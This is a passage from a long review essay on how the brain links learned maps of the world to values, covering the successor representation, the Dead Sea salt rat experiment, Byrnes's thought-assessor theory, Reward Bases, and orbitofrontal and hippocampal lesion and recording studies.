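M also depends on the animal's habits, because it counts the visits those habits lead to. If an animal has always turned left, M predicts few visits to the room on the right, so food placed there adds little to the value of the starting point. This may make the representation better suited to judging situations than to choosing actions. *A neural network model combining the successor representation and actor-critic methods* (2025) simulated an agent whose reward and punishment swapped locations. The agent adapted best when its critic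 used the successor representation and its action-selecting part used a plain code with one input per location. When the codes were reversed, 148 of 500 runs reached the step limit too early to be counted, compared with none for the best combination.

### A test in people

Ida Momennejad and colleagues tested the theory in 2017 by changing either the rewards or the route to them. The 58 participants each played 20 games. In each game, they learned two sequences of three images, and one sequence led to a larger reward than the other. They then saw only the later part of each sequence, without its starting image. In some games the rewards had swapped, and in others the second image of each sequence now led to the other sequence's third image. Finally, participants said which starting image they preferred.

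*Toward the Emergence of Intelligent Control* (2024) notes that researchers traditionally took both kinds of change as tests of planning with a model. The successor representation should handle only one of them. If the sequences originally led to rewards of 10 and 1, and later rewards count in full, the theories give these values for the better starting image:

| What changed | Correct new value | One stored value | Successor representation | Step-by-step planning |
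|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rewards swapped | 1 | 10 | 1 | 1 |
| Routes swapped | 1 | 10 | 10 | 1 |

When the routes swap, the starting image's row of M still predicts visits to the old final image. Only going through the whole sequence again would correct that row.

Participants changed their preferences more after reward changes than after route changes, by about 0.38 standard deviations, as the theory predicts. But they also changed their preferences more after route changes than in games where nothing had changed, by about 1.19 standard deviations. A pure successor representation predicts no adjustment after route changes, so it can't be the whole explanation. Participants also took longer to answer after route changes, which would make sense if they sometimes worked through the steps again. In a second experiment, participants chose their own way through the rooms of a castle, and they again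 adjusted better to reward changes than to route changes.

Russek and colleagues describe two ways to repair the theory. The brain could recompute M from a model of single steps when it has to decide, or it could replay past experiences during rest and use them to update M. Either would let the brain adjust somewhat to a new route.

A simpler explanation for the gap between the two conditions might be that people learn new rewards faster than new routes. *The successor representation in high-risk drinking and alcohol-related contexts* (2026), which tested 130 low-risk drinkers on a similar task, simulated a step-by-step planner with a learning rate of 0.9 for rewards and 0.3 for routes. After three exposures, this planner would learn 99.9% of a change in reward but only 66% of a change in route. Momennejad and colleagues have some evidence against this explanation, since their participants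 reached the learning criterion no sooner in one condition than in the other.

### The Dead Sea salt experiment

Momennejad's participants saw the new rewards before they had to choose. It is harder to explain how an animal can respond correctly to a need it has never had. *Instant Transformation of Learned Repulsion into Motivational "Wanting"* (Robinson and Berridge, 2013) tested whether 12 rats could do this.

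A tube delivered liquids directly into each rat's mouth. Whenever one metal lever came out of the wall, with its own sound, a squirt of water containing 9% salt followed, about three times as salty as seawater. A second lever signaled sugar solution, and a third signaled no liquid. The liquid came regardless of what the rat did. The rats learned to approach and nibble the sugar lever. They turned away from the salt lever and sometimes stayed pressed against the opposite wall.

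After at least 50 pairings, the researchers injected the rats with two drugs that imitate the body's signals of severe salt shortage. The next day they presented the levers without any liquid. The first time the salt lever appeared, the rats approached it and began to sniff, grasp and nibble it. They pressed it more than ten times as often as on any earlier day, although that much salt had always tasted disgusting to them.

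The change was specific to salt. The rats were no more attracted to the sugar lever than before, and still almost never approached the lever that predicted nothing. Most also licked their paws or stuck out their tongues towards the end of the salt lever's presentations, as rats normally do in response to pleasant tastes. When the researchers later delivered the salty water itself, these reactions were 40 times as frequent as on any earlier day.

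Once the rats had recovered, the salt lever lost much of its attraction. Robinson and Berridge point out that the rats had not tasted the 9% solution since the day of the test. But they had been free to drink a weaker salt solution for several days, and may have learned from it that salt no longer tasted as good. The first reversal is therefore better evidence than the second.

In a separate group of rats, the researchers measured Fos, a protein that marks recently active neurons. The combination of the lever and the salt shortage raised Fos most in the nucleus accumbens, the lower part of the striatum. The paper also lists the orbitofrontal cortex (OFC), on the underside of the frontal lobe, among the areas with raised activity, but the increase there was not statistically significant (p = 0.11).

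### Byrnes's scorecard

Steven Byrnes, a physicist who became an AI safety researcher, has proposed a more detailed answer to how inborn drives could read a learned code. He applies it to the salt experiment in *Incentive Learning vs Dead Sea Salt Experiment* (2024). He presents it as his own hypothesis and not as the consensus of neuroscientists. It works as follows:

1. The cortex produces a "thought", which is its current pattern of activity. A thought can include what the animal perceives, what it is doing and what it expects to happen.
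2. Hundreds or thousands of small circuits, mostly in the striatum and nearby areas, read this activity. Byrnes calls them "thought assessors". Each learns to predict one inborn signal, such as the one for salivating or crying, and corrects itself when the real signal arrives. Any cortical activity can serve as input if it helps the prediction.
3. Together, the predictions form a "scorecard". The meaning of each entry is fixed by the signal it predicts, so genes can connect circuits to the "salt is coming" entry without any information about which cortical cells represent a lever.
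4. Fixed circuits in the hypothalamus and brainstem combine the scorecard with the state of the body and produce a "valence", an overall signal of how good the thought is. One entry on the scorecard is a learned guess at this valence. The fixed circuits can accept the guess or override it.
5. A thought with positive valence persists and can lead to action. One with negative valence fades, and the cortex produces another.

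Suppose the learned guess for the salt lever is −0.8 and the prediction of salt is 0.9. Normally the fixed circuits use the guess, and the rat retreats. When the rat's body is short of salt, an inborn rule (respond positively if salt is needed and expected) overrides the guess, and the rat approaches.

A thought assessor is a readout trained on labels from inborn circuits. This solves part of the ontology problem well, because constant correction would help the readout keep up with a changing cortical code. LeCun's design does not specify how its hard-wired cost would read learned states. However, a thought assessor can learn only distinctions that are present in its labels. It would make the same prediction for sugar and for an artificial sweetener that triggers the same inborn taste signal.

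A neuroscientist sympathetic to the theory collects some supporting evidence in an essay in the magazine Asterisk. A disproportionate share of the cell types in the mouse brain are in the hypothalamus, midbrain and brainstem, as one would expect if evolution had built many specialized circuits there. Fruit flies have about 20 kinds of dopamine neurons, which send signals to different compartments of a learning center. Both findings fit a brain divided into learned and fixed parts, and the fly evidence also fits many separate teaching signals. But neither shows that thought assessors exist, and the neuroscientist calls the theory "far from validated in its details".

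One reader objected that vividly imagining a cake activates the idea of eating it more strongly than looking for a cash machine to buy the ingredients does, even though looking for the cash machine is more likely to lead to cake. Byrnes replied that the cortex must contain signals that separate workable plans from fantasies, since people can tell the two apart, and that the assessors would learn to use them. The reply is plausible, but it leaves much of the problem unsolved because nobody has identified these signals. In June 2025 Byrnes cited new work by Nadine Dijkstra, Stephen Fleming and colleagues to support the idea that stronger activation makes a thought seem more real. In January 2026 he rewrote this part of the theory so that it no longer depends on exactly what the signals are.

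Byrnes has also changed his mind about the salt experiment. In 2024 he marked his earlier post about it, *Inner Alignment in Salt-Starved Rats*, as deprecated because of its mistakes.

### Other explanations of the salt result

Robinson and Berridge explain their result with a formula from *A Neural Computational Model of Incentive Salience* (2009). The additive form of the formula gives a cue's current value as r + log κ + γV(s′), where r is the value the animal has learned and κ depends on its bodily state. Normally κ is 1, so log κ is 0 and the learned value is unchanged. If r is −1 and no further reward follows, the cue becomes attractive once κ exceeds about 2.72. But a single κ for every cue would also have raised the values of the other two levers, and the rats' behaviour towards those didn't change. So κ has to be specific to salt, and the brain must already have learned that this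 lever predicts salt. Robinson and Berridge accept this, and say that the rats used a sensory memory of saltiness, separate from any memory of how good it was.

Millidge, Song and colleagues (2024), in *Reward Bases*, build this separation into the learning rule. The brain learns a value V_i for each type of reward, such as food, water or salt, and weights it by the current need m_i:

V(s) = Σ_i m_i · V_i(s).

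If the salt lever predicts one unit of salt, V_salt is 1. Since m_salt is −1 in a normal rat and +1 in a salt-depleted one, depletion changes the lever's value from −1 to +1 with no relearning. The sugar lever predicts no salt, so its value stays the same.

This model is a compressed successor representation. In the earlier example, it would store 0.8 for food and 0.2 for water, and would give the same values as V = Mr. It needs less memory than M. For a room with 36 locations and three types of reward, Reward Bases stores 36 × 3 = 108 numbers, while M has 36 × 36 = 1,296. However, the types of reward must be fixed in advance, whereas M can work with any set of weights. Millidge and colleagues argue that evolution could have fixed the important ones, and that a simple mechanism is more plausible because even fruit flies, which have no cortex, adjust their behaviour to their needs. They also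 re-analysed recordings of 19 dopamine neurons in one monkey and found that 7 responded differently to the value of juice and of banana, a result they call preliminary.

The full successor representation can also explain the salt result if the weight on salt changes from negative to positive. But the rats could not have learned the new weight from experience, so it must come from an inborn link between the taste of salt and the body's need for it. Reward Bases and Byrnes's theory assume the same link. Step-by-step planning would also explain the result with such a link, but not if the planner relied on memories of how good salt had been.

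Some models explain why salt itself becomes rewarding but not why the rats first approach the lever. *Homeostatic Reinforcement Theory Accounts for Sodium Appetitive State- and Taste-Dependent Dopamine Responding* (2023) uses a drive that grows as the body moves away from its ideal state, and models of this family define reward as a reduction in that drive. Millidge and colleagues object that such models usually learn one overall value, which can't change until the animal tastes the salt again. The recordings in *Limbic control over the homeostatic need for sodium* (2019) don't explain the first approach either, because they show dopamine responses to the taste itself. Dopamine neurons fell below their normal activity when rats tasted salt, but after sodium depletion they responded more strongly to salt than to sugar.

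The salt experiment is therefore strong evidence against a single stored value, but it doesn't favour Byrnes's theory over Reward Bases or a successor representation with inborn weights. Byrnes also considers whether the rats had learned to value salt from experience. They may have been slightly short of salt at times while growing up, and their food probably tasted slightly salty, so they could have learned that salt is good when the body needs it and generalized from that. Byrnes thinks this is less likely, but worth checking.

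### Why thirsty rats sometimes choose badly

An experiment by Anthony Dickinson and Bernard Balleine seems to contradict the salt result. Hungry rats learned to press a lever for sugar-water and pull a chain for food pellets. When the researchers later tested them thirsty, with the lever and chain disconnected, the rats pressed no more than they pulled. Other rats had drunk sugar-water while thirsty before they saw the lever, and these pressed much more than they pulled. The rats apparently had to learn from experience that sugar-water is especially good when they are thirsty.

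Byrnes thinks timing mainly explains the difference. The salt arrived as the salt lever withdrew, so the thought of the lever could set off a prediction of salt. In the thirst experiment, a rat had to press the lever, walk to the dispenser and open a flap. Byrnes proposes that predictions of bodily reactions fade over even a few seconds, while the learned guess at valence can extend much further ahead. But that guess reflects the thirst only if the rat has drunk sugar-water while thirsty.

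Balleine's results from 1992 support this. Rats trained while hungry kept pressing the food lever when full, but seldom opened the flap. Rats trained while full and then tested while hungry did the opposite. The smell of food behind the flap could explain the difference between the two actions, but a more systematic study in 1995 also found that experience mattered less for actions with almost immediate results.

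In a 1983 experiment that looks like a counterexample, salt-starved rats pressed a lever more often without any new experience of salt. The lever had opened a door to salty water for one group and to plain water for the other, which got salty water without pressing the lever. Both groups pressed equally often. Byrnes concludes that the rats had not linked salt to the lever, and that the cage reminded them of salt and made them generally eager to act. This seems a good explanation of an odd result, though he devised it afterwards.

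The thirst experiment is a problem for Reward Bases. The model's simplest form predicts that thirst will immediately raise the value of the sugar-water lever. Millidge and colleagues also describe a version in which each change in V_i is proportional to m_i², so animals learn more about what they currently need. A hungry rat with no thirst has an m close to 0 for water, so it would learn almost nothing about the lever's water. Salt with an m of −1 would still produce normal learning, because the square is 1. This version fits the salt result and the failure of the thirsty rats, but it doesn't explain why drinking sugar-water while thirsty helped the other rats, which also learned about the lever only while hungry.

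Byrnes's theory covers more of these results but is more flexible. He allows different bodily predictions to fade at different rates, and one commenter noted that his "time" could refer to several things, including the delay over which an assessor learns and the delay the animal imagines. In January 2026 Byrnes added that he had oversimplified, at least for people. Dickinson once got sick after eating watermelon and drinking too much wine, and felt no nausea the next day until he was close to a watermelon stall. That fits predictions that fade quickly. But after he tasted watermelon again and gagged, even the distant idea of it would presumably have nauseated him, so some bodily predictions must reach further.

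### What damage to the cortical map should do

The theories give the cortex different jobs, so they predict different effects if part of its map is lost.

| Theory | What the cortex provides | Expected effect of damage to its map |
|---|---|---|
| Successor representation | predicted visits, M | Cues no longer change in value when needs change, but food itself does. |
| Reward Bases | the identity of the cue | Cues still change in value if the animal can recognize them. |
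| Byrnes's theory | the thoughts that assessors read | Predictions based on the lost activity fail. Inborn reactions to tastes survive, and assessors can relearn from the remaining activity. |

The clearest test would be to remove a frontal area that predicts outcomes and leave the sensory areas intact. If that area held M, the rats should keep avoiding the salt lever when short of salt. Under Reward Bases, they should still approach it. Byrnes's theory allows either result, but continued approach would be natural because an assessor could use the sight and sound of the lever directly. The damage should impair plans with several steps more than it impairs this approach.

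In practice the predictions are less definite. Both the hippocampus and the frontal cortex show evidence of a successor representation, so damage to one might leave a usable copy in the other. Stored values may also keep an animal's old habits going, which would hide the loss until its needs changed. Byrnes says he can usually think of several quite different explanations for the behavior of monkeys with parts of the OFC and amygdala switched off.

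### How a drive attaches to an abstract idea

Salt is an easy case because the tongue detects it. Many human motives concern things that people have no inborn detector for. The essay in Asterisk gives the example of shame after making a mistake in front of an admired scientist. The hypothalamus has no representation of "scientist", and nothing in the successor representation determines what weight r should give to such a person's respect.

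Byrnes's theory is a partial answer. An assessor could learn to connect the idea of an admired scientist with an inborn shame signal if the two had occurred together. Asterisk describes how this might work for laughter. Inborn circuits could trigger laughter when an animal detects a little danger but is basically safe, as in tickling. An assessor that learns to predict this signal could respond to increasingly abstract mixtures of threat and safety, including jokes.

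This explains how a signal could spread to new ideas, but not what first triggers it. For example, young songbirds memorize an older bird's song, and their dopamine neurons respond to how closely their own notes match it. Asterisk suggests that the bird first builds something like a thought assessor for the match. But an assessor learns by predicting an inborn signal, so some other circuit would already have to compare the bird's notes with its memory. For human social motives, even the inborn signals are mostly unknown. Byrnes says that science can't yet explain which inborn circuits make him sometimes want to do a silly dance in front of a mirror.

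## Lesion and inactivation experiments in rats

If the cortex supplies a map of the situation and other regions supply the values, an animal with a damaged map should still learn what is good but confuse situations that only the map could tell apart. Researchers have tested this in rats by destroying or silencing neurons in the OFC or the hippocampus, a structure involved in memory and navigation, and looking for changes in dopamine signals and behavior. Most of these experiments come from Geoffrey Schoenbaum's laboratory at the US National Institute on Drug Abuse, so they are less independent than the same number of experiments from different laboratories would be.

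### Dopamine neurons after damage to the OFC

In the laboratory's main task, a rat smells one of three odors and then goes to one of two wells for sugar water. One odor means only the left well will give a reward, another means only the right well will, and the third means the rat can choose. These meanings never change. But several times per session, without warning, the researchers change how soon each well delivers the reward or how much it delivers. After each change, the rat gets some rewards it didn't expect and doesn't get others it did expect.

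The researchers destroyed about a third of the OFC on one side of the brain in seven rats and gave six others a sham operation. They then recorded dopamine neurons on the same side. Because the other hemisphere was intact, the lesioned rats performed as well as the controls, so differences in behavior couldn't explain differences in the neurons' activity.

In the controls, dopamine neurons fired more when an unexpected reward arrived and less when an expected one didn't, and both responses faded as the rats learned. In the lesioned rats, unexpected rewards produced a smaller response that hardly faded, and no neuron fired significantly less when an expected reward was missing. The neurons still responded differently to the odors for the better and worse wells, but the difference was smaller. When the rat was free to choose, the neurons no longer fired more after the rat had decided on the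 better well.

The results only partly fit the obvious explanation, that the OFC supplies dopamine neurons with the expected reward. If the lesion had removed every stored value V, the reward prediction error would equal the reward. That would explain why the response didn't fade, but then the first response to a new reward should have been at least as large as normal, and the neurons shouldn't have distinguished the odors at all.

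A partial loss of value doesn't fit the results either. If a fraction f of the value-learning neurons is gone, the rest will keep learning until the errors disappear, which happens when their values reach V/(1 − f). With half of them gone, the remaining neurons learn values twice as large, and the errors end up normal. No neurons in the lesioned group showed normal errors, as some should have if the lesions had worked fully in some rats and not at all in others.

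The best-fitting model left value learning intact but removed distinctions between states. The two forced-choice odors smell different, so the model can still learn a value for each. After the free-choice odor, however, "heading for the better well" and "heading for the worse well" differ only in what the rat has decided, and the lesioned model treats them as one state.

Suppose the better well gives a reward of 1, the other gives 0, and the rat visits them equally often. The merged state then has a value of 0.5. When a previously unrewarded well starts giving the reward, a normal rat's prediction error starts at 1 and falls to 0 as it learns. With the merged state, the error starts at 0.5 and stays there, so the dopamine response is smaller and doesn't fade. A missing reward gives an error of −0.5, but this is hard to see in the recordings because dopamine neurons already fire slowly, so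 their firing can't drop much. The model assumes that a negative error changes firing only a fifth as much as a positive one. An evaluator likewise assigns an intermediate value when a latent state merges a real diamond with a perfect copy.

*Orbitofrontal Cortex as a Cognitive Map of Task Space* (Wilson, Takahashi and colleagues, 2014) turned this into a general theory. It proposes that the OFC labels the current state of a task, using memory when the senses aren't enough, and that other regions learn a value for each label. This would explain some older results in monkeys. In one task, the reward was always on the side the monkey had not chosen last time, and there was a five-second pause between trials. Normal monkeys were right about 90% of the time, while monkeys with OFC lesions were still at chance after 2,000 trials. But lesioned monkeys could learn to alternate when there was no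 pause, so they could apparently learn the values as long as they didn't have to remember their last choice.

The theory also makes testable predictions. When a lever stops delivering food, normal animals seem to keep the old association and learn a second one alongside it, which is why they relearn quickly if the food returns. Wilson and colleagues predict that animals without an orbitofrontal cortex (OFC) will overwrite the old association and so relearn no faster than they first learned.

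Experiments that temporarily silence the OFC support the general idea. Vertechi, Lottem and colleagues (2020) trained mice on a foraging task that required them to infer a hidden state. Silencing either the OFC or the anterior cingulate cortex affected their performance, but only silencing the OFC made them abandon the inference-based strategy. Neuroscience News' *Brain's Hidden Inference Engine Revealed* describes rats that waited for water during hidden periods of large or small rewards. The rats normally adjusted how long they waited to the kind of period they seemed to be in, but lost this ability when researchers silenced the OFC. They continued to adjust their waiting to the size of the reward on offer, so they still valued water.

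### Damage to the hippocampus

In *Expectancy-related changes in firing of dopamine neurons depend on hippocampus*, Zhang, Takahashi and colleagues (2024) repeated the odor task with five controls and nine rats that had lost about half of the hippocampus on one side. They counted the neurons whose response to a changed reward differed significantly between the first and last five trials after the switch.

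| Type of error | Controls (44 reward-responsive neurons) | Hippocampal lesions (66 reward-responsive neurons) |
|---|---|---|
| Positive (unexpected reward) | 13 (30%) | 5 (8%) |
| Negative (missing reward) | 7 (16%) | 2 (3%) |

Zhang and colleagues say that the neurons in lesioned rats failed to respond to either kind of surprise. The loss was clearly large, but their claim is slightly too strong, because one of their analyses still found a small change in the response to unexpected rewards.

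The responses to the odors were nearly normal, which was more puzzling. After each switch, the neurons began to fire more for the odor that now led to the better reward, and the two groups didn't differ significantly on forced-choice trials. In the standard theory, an odor's value changes because errors at the time of reward pass back to it, so with those errors mostly gone, the odors' values should have stopped changing.

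Zhang and colleagues first tried a model like the one for the OFC, in which the lesion made the rat confuse the two wells. The model lost the reward errors, but it also lost the changes in the odor responses. It predicted a strong response when a second drop of sugar water first appeared, which the lesioned rats didn't show.

Their second model fitted much better. It has a separate set of states for each block of trials, because the rats had trained for a long time and probably knew what kinds of block to expect. In the model, the lesion increases uncertainty about which block is current. This makes a change in reward less surprising, because a change of block can easily explain it.

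For example, suppose an extra drop arrives on 95% of trials in a "big" block and 1% of trials in a "small" one. If a rat starts out thinking there is a 0.1% chance it is in a big block, one extra drop raises this to about 9%, and the drop is still mostly a surprise. If it starts at 15%, the minimum probability of any block in the lesioned model, the extra drop raises it to 94%. The rat then expects big rewards without learning anything new about the well. The odors in that block already have their own values, so the rat's responses to them also change.

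The same basic model could reproduce the effects of other lesions. To simulate OFC damage, Zhang and colleagues made the model confuse the two wells within a trial. To simulate damage to the ventral (lower) striatum, they stopped it from learning how long each state lasts, because rats with that damage show errors when the number of drops changes but not when the timing does. They conclude that the OFC separates states that look alike after an action, the hippocampus keeps track of the block, and the ventral striatum keeps track of time.

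This division of labor is plausible, and it's impressive that one model can reproduce three patterns of damage. However, Zhang and colleagues chose each alteration to the model after seeing the data it had to explain. They also don't claim that the hippocampus represents only blocks. It may represent the wells too, with the OFC making up for the loss when the hippocampus is damaged.

### Inferring value from a neutral sound

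In the odor task, every state is close to a reward. Sensory preconditioning tests whether an animal can connect a reward to something that never came with one. It has three phases:

1. The rat hears sound A followed by sound B, and sound C followed by sound D. There is no food.
2. B now comes with food, and D comes with nothing.
3. The rat hears A and C alone.

A normal rat goes to the food cup more during A than during C. It has never received food with A, so it must have combined two things it learned separately: that A leads to B, and that B leads to food.

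Sadacca, Wied and colleagues (2018), in *Orbitofrontal neurons signal sensory associations underlying model-based inference*, recorded 266 OFC neurons in 21 rats during the first phase. Neurons that responded strongly to one sound tended to respond strongly to its partner. The correlation was 0.74 for A and B and 0.75 for C and D, compared with 0.16 and 0.23 for sounds from different pairs. Some of this correlation might have arisen because partners were always next to each other in time. But in the rats that later showed they had learned the pairs, a program that identified sounds from the neurons' activity confused partners more often on the second day than on the first. This suggests that the neurons had learned the links before the sounds had any value.

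In *Responding to preconditioned cues is devaluation sensitive and requires orbitofrontal cortex*, Hart, Sharpe and colleagues (2020) tested whether rats need this activity. They used light to silence the OFC in 21 rats while the paired sounds played, and gave the same light to 22 control rats whose neurons didn't respond to it. Both groups later learned normally that B meant food. In the final test, the controls responded more to A than to C, but the rats whose OFC had been silenced did not.

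The statistical evidence is modest (p = 0.04 for the difference between the groups). Hart and colleagues didn't silence the OFC just before or after the sounds, so they don't know exactly when it has to be active. But the result makes it unlikely that the OFC activity was only a by-product of learning elsewhere.

They also checked what the controls had learned about A. Some of these rats ate the food and then immediately received a drug that made them ill, while others received the drug a day later. The first group responded less to A at the start of the next test. The rats seem to have expected the particular food, because the illness should not have changed a value stored for A itself.

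In *Striatal dopamine signals errors in prediction across different informational domains*, Costa, Shimbo and colleagues (2025) silenced the OFC during the final test instead. They used a drug that acts on an artificial receptor, which eight rats had in their OFC neurons and six controls lacked. Both groups responded more to B than to D, but only the controls responded more to A than to C. Silencing the OFC therefore removed the inferred value of A but spared the directly learned value of B.

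The groups were small. The controls' p-value of 0.031 is the lowest this test can give with six rats, so all six must have responded more to A. The evidence that the groups differed from each other is weaker (p = 0.043 on a one-sided test).

We would expect this pattern if the OFC supplies the link from A to B and another region stores the value of B. It doesn't show how the brain uses the link, since step-by-step planning and a successor representation could both pass value from B to A.

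Costa and colleagues also measured dopamine in the nucleus accumbens during the test. Silencing the OFC reduced the response to A and left the responses to the other sounds about the same. But the controls had similar dopamine responses to A and C, even though they behaved differently towards the two sounds. An earlier study had found that dopamine neurons fire more for A than for C. Costa and colleagues suggest several reasons for the discrepancy, such as local processes in the striatum that alter dopamine release. Until someone explains it, the behavioral results are better evidence that the OFC is needed for inferred value than the dopamine results are.

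### Dopamine errors about sounds and flavors

The measurements from the first phase were more surprising, because dopamine responded to errors about sounds that had never predicted reward. All four sounds produced a burst of dopamine at first, and the bursts shrank with repetition. They shrank faster for B and D, which the rats could predict, than for the unpredictable A and C, a difference that novelty alone would not explain.

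Costa and colleagues ruled out some simpler explanations with two more groups of rats. In one group of five, they reversed the order of the sounds, and the responses to B and D returned as soon as these sounds came first. In another group of six, they swapped the second sounds, so that D followed A and B followed C. Dopamine rose again, although B and D were familiar and still came second. The rats must have expected a particular sound, and dopamine reflected the error in that expectation. This is hard to explain with theories like Reward Bases, which have a separate error for each type of reward but none for a sound that predicts no reward.

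Dopamine neurons also respond when a reward changes in kind but not in value. In *Dopaminergic responses to identity prediction errors depend differently on the orbitofrontal cortex* (Takahashi, Zhang and colleagues, 2024), rats performed the odor task for chocolate or vanilla milk, which they liked equally. When the researchers switched the flavors, dopamine neurons in control rats briefly fired more.

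Lesions of the OFC and the hippocampus both removed this temporary increase. After hippocampal lesions, firing stayed as low as it normally is once a rat has learned the new flavor, whereas after OFC lesions it stayed as high as it normally is just after a switch. Takahashi and colleagues describe the neurons as "blind" to the change after hippocampal lesions and "constantly surprised" after OFC lesions. They infer that the OFC is an important source of predictions about which reward is coming, while the hippocampus provides support from memory. OFC lesions had a subtler effect on errors about the number of drops, so some other region can probably predict much of a reward's value without the OFC.

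This fits the earlier study's hippocampal results well, but it isn't a fully independent confirmation, because both studies used the same control rats and the same rats with hippocampal lesions. The difference between the two kinds of lesion was in overall firing level (p = 0.03), since neither group showed a clear change when the flavor switched.

If dopamine signals errors in predicting sounds and flavors as well as value, it may help train the brain's map as well as its evaluator. Dreamer separates these jobs more, using one set of errors to learn to predict inputs and another to train its critic. A shared teaching signal would make the map and the evaluator less independent than the standard theory suggests, though it would not by itself give them a shared code.

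### Learning values and making choices

The preconditioning test suggests that rats use the OFC when they decide what to do. *Value representations in the rodent orbitofrontal cortex drive learning, not choice* (Miller, Botvinick and colleagues, 2022) reports evidence against this from a different task.

The rats first chose between two ports. One choice led to a left outcome port 80% of the time and a right one 20% of the time, and the other choice reversed these odds. The rats then had to go to whichever outcome port lit up. At any time, one outcome port gave water on 80% of visits and the other on 20%, and these odds switched without warning.

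This design separates the values that rats learn from the values they use to choose. A rat learns a value V(o) for each outcome port o from the water it receives there. It can then calculate the value of each choice port c:

Q(c) = Σ_o P(o | c) · V(o).

If the outcome ports are worth 0.8 and 0.2, the better choice is worth 0.8 × 0.8 + 0.2 × 0.2 = 0.68, and the other is worth 0.32. The rats' behavior fitted a combination of this kind of planning and a tendency to repeat earlier choices.

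Miller and colleagues recorded 477 single neurons or small clusters in the orbitofrontal cortex (OFC) of six rats. The firing of about 36% varied with the value of the outcome port the rat had reached, but only 7% varied with the difference in value between the two choices, and 13% with the value of the chosen one. In another nine rats, silencing the OFC while they received the outcome made their next choice less consistent with planning. Silencing it after the outcome, until the next choice, had no significant effect.

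The details of the impairment were also informative. After each outcome, a rat combines its old estimate with the new result, roughly as

new V = a · (old V) + b · (reward), plus a constant.

The old estimate reflects the outcomes of earlier trials. If silencing the OFC disrupted the use of the new reward, the latest outcome should have had less influence on the next choice. If it disrupted the old estimate, outcomes from earlier trials should have had less influence, and this is what happened. Disrupting choice itself would have weakened the influence of all the outcomes, including the latest. Miller and colleagues conclude that the OFC supplies expected values to a learning process elsewhere in the brain and has little direct role in choice.

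This result fits the dopamine experiments, in which OFC damage changed the errors that drive learning. *Orbitofrontal neurons signal reward predictions, not reward prediction errors*, a 2018 study, also supports the idea that the OFC provides an input to the error but doesn't calculate it. The result is harder to reconcile with sensory preconditioning, where silencing the OFC at the final test was enough to remove the response to A. Miller and colleagues also cite experiments in mice and monkeys in which disrupting the OFC changed choices on the same trial.

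They suggest that the OFC may help to update an animal's strategy whenever it has to combine new information with what it already knows. In their task, this would happen between one outcome and the next choice. In preconditioning, it could happen during the test, when the rat first has to combine "A leads to B" with "B leads to food". This seems a good way to reconcile the results, and it fits experiments in which rats could choose between familiar foods without the OFC but needed it after researchers changed the foods' relative values. If this is right, neither "learning" nor "choice" describes the OFC's role well, because the same calculation can serve either.

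### Why lesions don't reveal the code

Damage to a region can show that normal valuation depends on it, but the region could contribute in several ways. A permanent lesion also gives the rest of the brain time to adapt. Under Byrnes's theory, for example, assessors should relearn from whatever activity remains. Temporary silencing reduces this problem, but its effects can still have more than one explanation. In *Orbitofrontal cortex contributes to context-dependent timing under ambiguity* (2026), mice without a working OFC made more lapses as the sounds they relied on became more ambiguous. They may have been unable to infer the hidden state from the sounds, or lost track of which block they were in.

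Finding out what the OFC passes on is harder still. In the odor task, it could send a label, "better well" or "worse well", and the striatum could look up a value of 1 or 0. Or the striatum could store the average value of 0.5, and the OFC could send a correction of +0.5 or −0.5. Both arrangements give the right values with the OFC intact, and 0.5 for either well without it. The state model did better than three models of lost value information, but none of the three included this kind of correction.

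The OFC's signal may also change form before it reaches the dopamine neurons. When the researchers electrically stimulated the OFC in anesthetized rats, 11 of 15 dopamine neurons fired less. But the OFC's output neurons excite the cells they connect to, so the effect probably passed through at least one other group of neurons. So even a complete description of the OFC's code might not match what the dopamine neurons receive.

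The same limitation would apply to an artificial network. Deleting OthelloGPT's representation of the board would ruin a readout of the discs' colors, but it wouldn't show whether the network had stored the discs as "black" and "white" or as "mine" and "yours".

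## Recordings and brain imaging of value and task state

Recordings from neurons and brain scans can show what information a region contains and in what form, which lesions can't. In the OFC and the nearby ventromedial prefrontal cortex (vmPFC), close to the midline of the frontal lobe, researchers have found signals for both the state of a task and the value of what is on offer. The brain's evaluator and world model would have no translation problem if they used the same neurons in the same way. But signals in the same place can still have different codes, so it matters exactly what each experiment compared.

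### A store of values or a map of the task

The idea that the OFC holds values comes largely from a 2006 experiment by Camillo Padoa-Schioppa and John Assad. They offered monkeys various amounts of different juices and used the monkeys' choices to infer how much they liked each one. The Scientist's *Choosy cortex* reports that some OFC neurons fired for only one type of juice, while others fired for either. We would expect neurons of the second kind if the brain compares unlike things on a single scale, often called a "common currency".

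Barack (2025), in *Theory Change in Cognitive Neurobiology*, points out that monkeys with OFC damage learn which objects bring food as well as other monkeys do, which is hard to explain if, as this theory holds, the OFC stores the values. They have difficulty later, when they have eaten their fill of a favorite food but tend to keep choosing the object that brings it. OFC neurons also distinguish between the rules of a task, even though a rule need not have any value.

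The rival theory from the rat lesion studies, that the OFC labels the current state of a task, emerged in the early 2010s. Schuck, Cai and colleagues (2016), in *Human Orbitofrontal Cortex Represents a Cognitive Map of State Space*, tested it with a 16-state task. People in a scanner saw superimposed pictures of faces and houses and had to remember earlier trials to know which of the two to judge. The researchers could decode the hidden parts of the state from OFC activity, and decoding accuracy was related to how well people did the task.

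The map theory also has problems. Barack describes monkeys with extensive OFC lesions that had to choose one type of picture four times in a row and then switch to another type, with no on-screen cue to their place in the sequence. They did as well as healthy monkeys. The hippocampus and the anterior cingulate cortex also represent task states, so representing them can't be what sets the OFC apart.

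Supporters of the two theories now disagree less than the theories' names suggest. Supporters of the map theory accept that value can be one component of a state. Knudsen and Wallis reassess the value theory in *Taking stock of value in the orbitofrontal cortex*, and Barack credits them with a compromise in which the OFC sets or updates the values of states that other regions may represent. But a 2025 review, *Emotion, Motivation, Reasoning, and How Their Brain Systems Are Related*, still describes the OFC as the first stage of cortical processing to represent reward value. Rao, Six and colleagues (2025), in *Orbitofrontal-sensory cortical interactions in learning and adaptive decision-making*, conclude that no theory yet properly reconciles the two roles.

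### Context and value in the vmPFC

Moneta, Garvert and colleagues (2023), in *Task state representations in vmPFC mediate relevant and irrelevant value signals*, looked for both value and task state in the ventromedial prefrontal cortex (vmPFC). Their 35 participants learned that each of four colors and four directions of motion was worth 10, 30, 50 or 70 points. They then chose between two clouds of moving, colored dots. A cue indicated whether color or motion counted, and this context stayed the same for four to seven trials.

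Suppose only color counts, and the left cloud's color is worth 70 points and the right cloud's 50. The correct choice is the left cloud, with an expected value of 70. If the left cloud's motion is worth 10 points and the right cloud's 30, the irrelevant feature favors the wrong cloud, and the highest motion value is 30.

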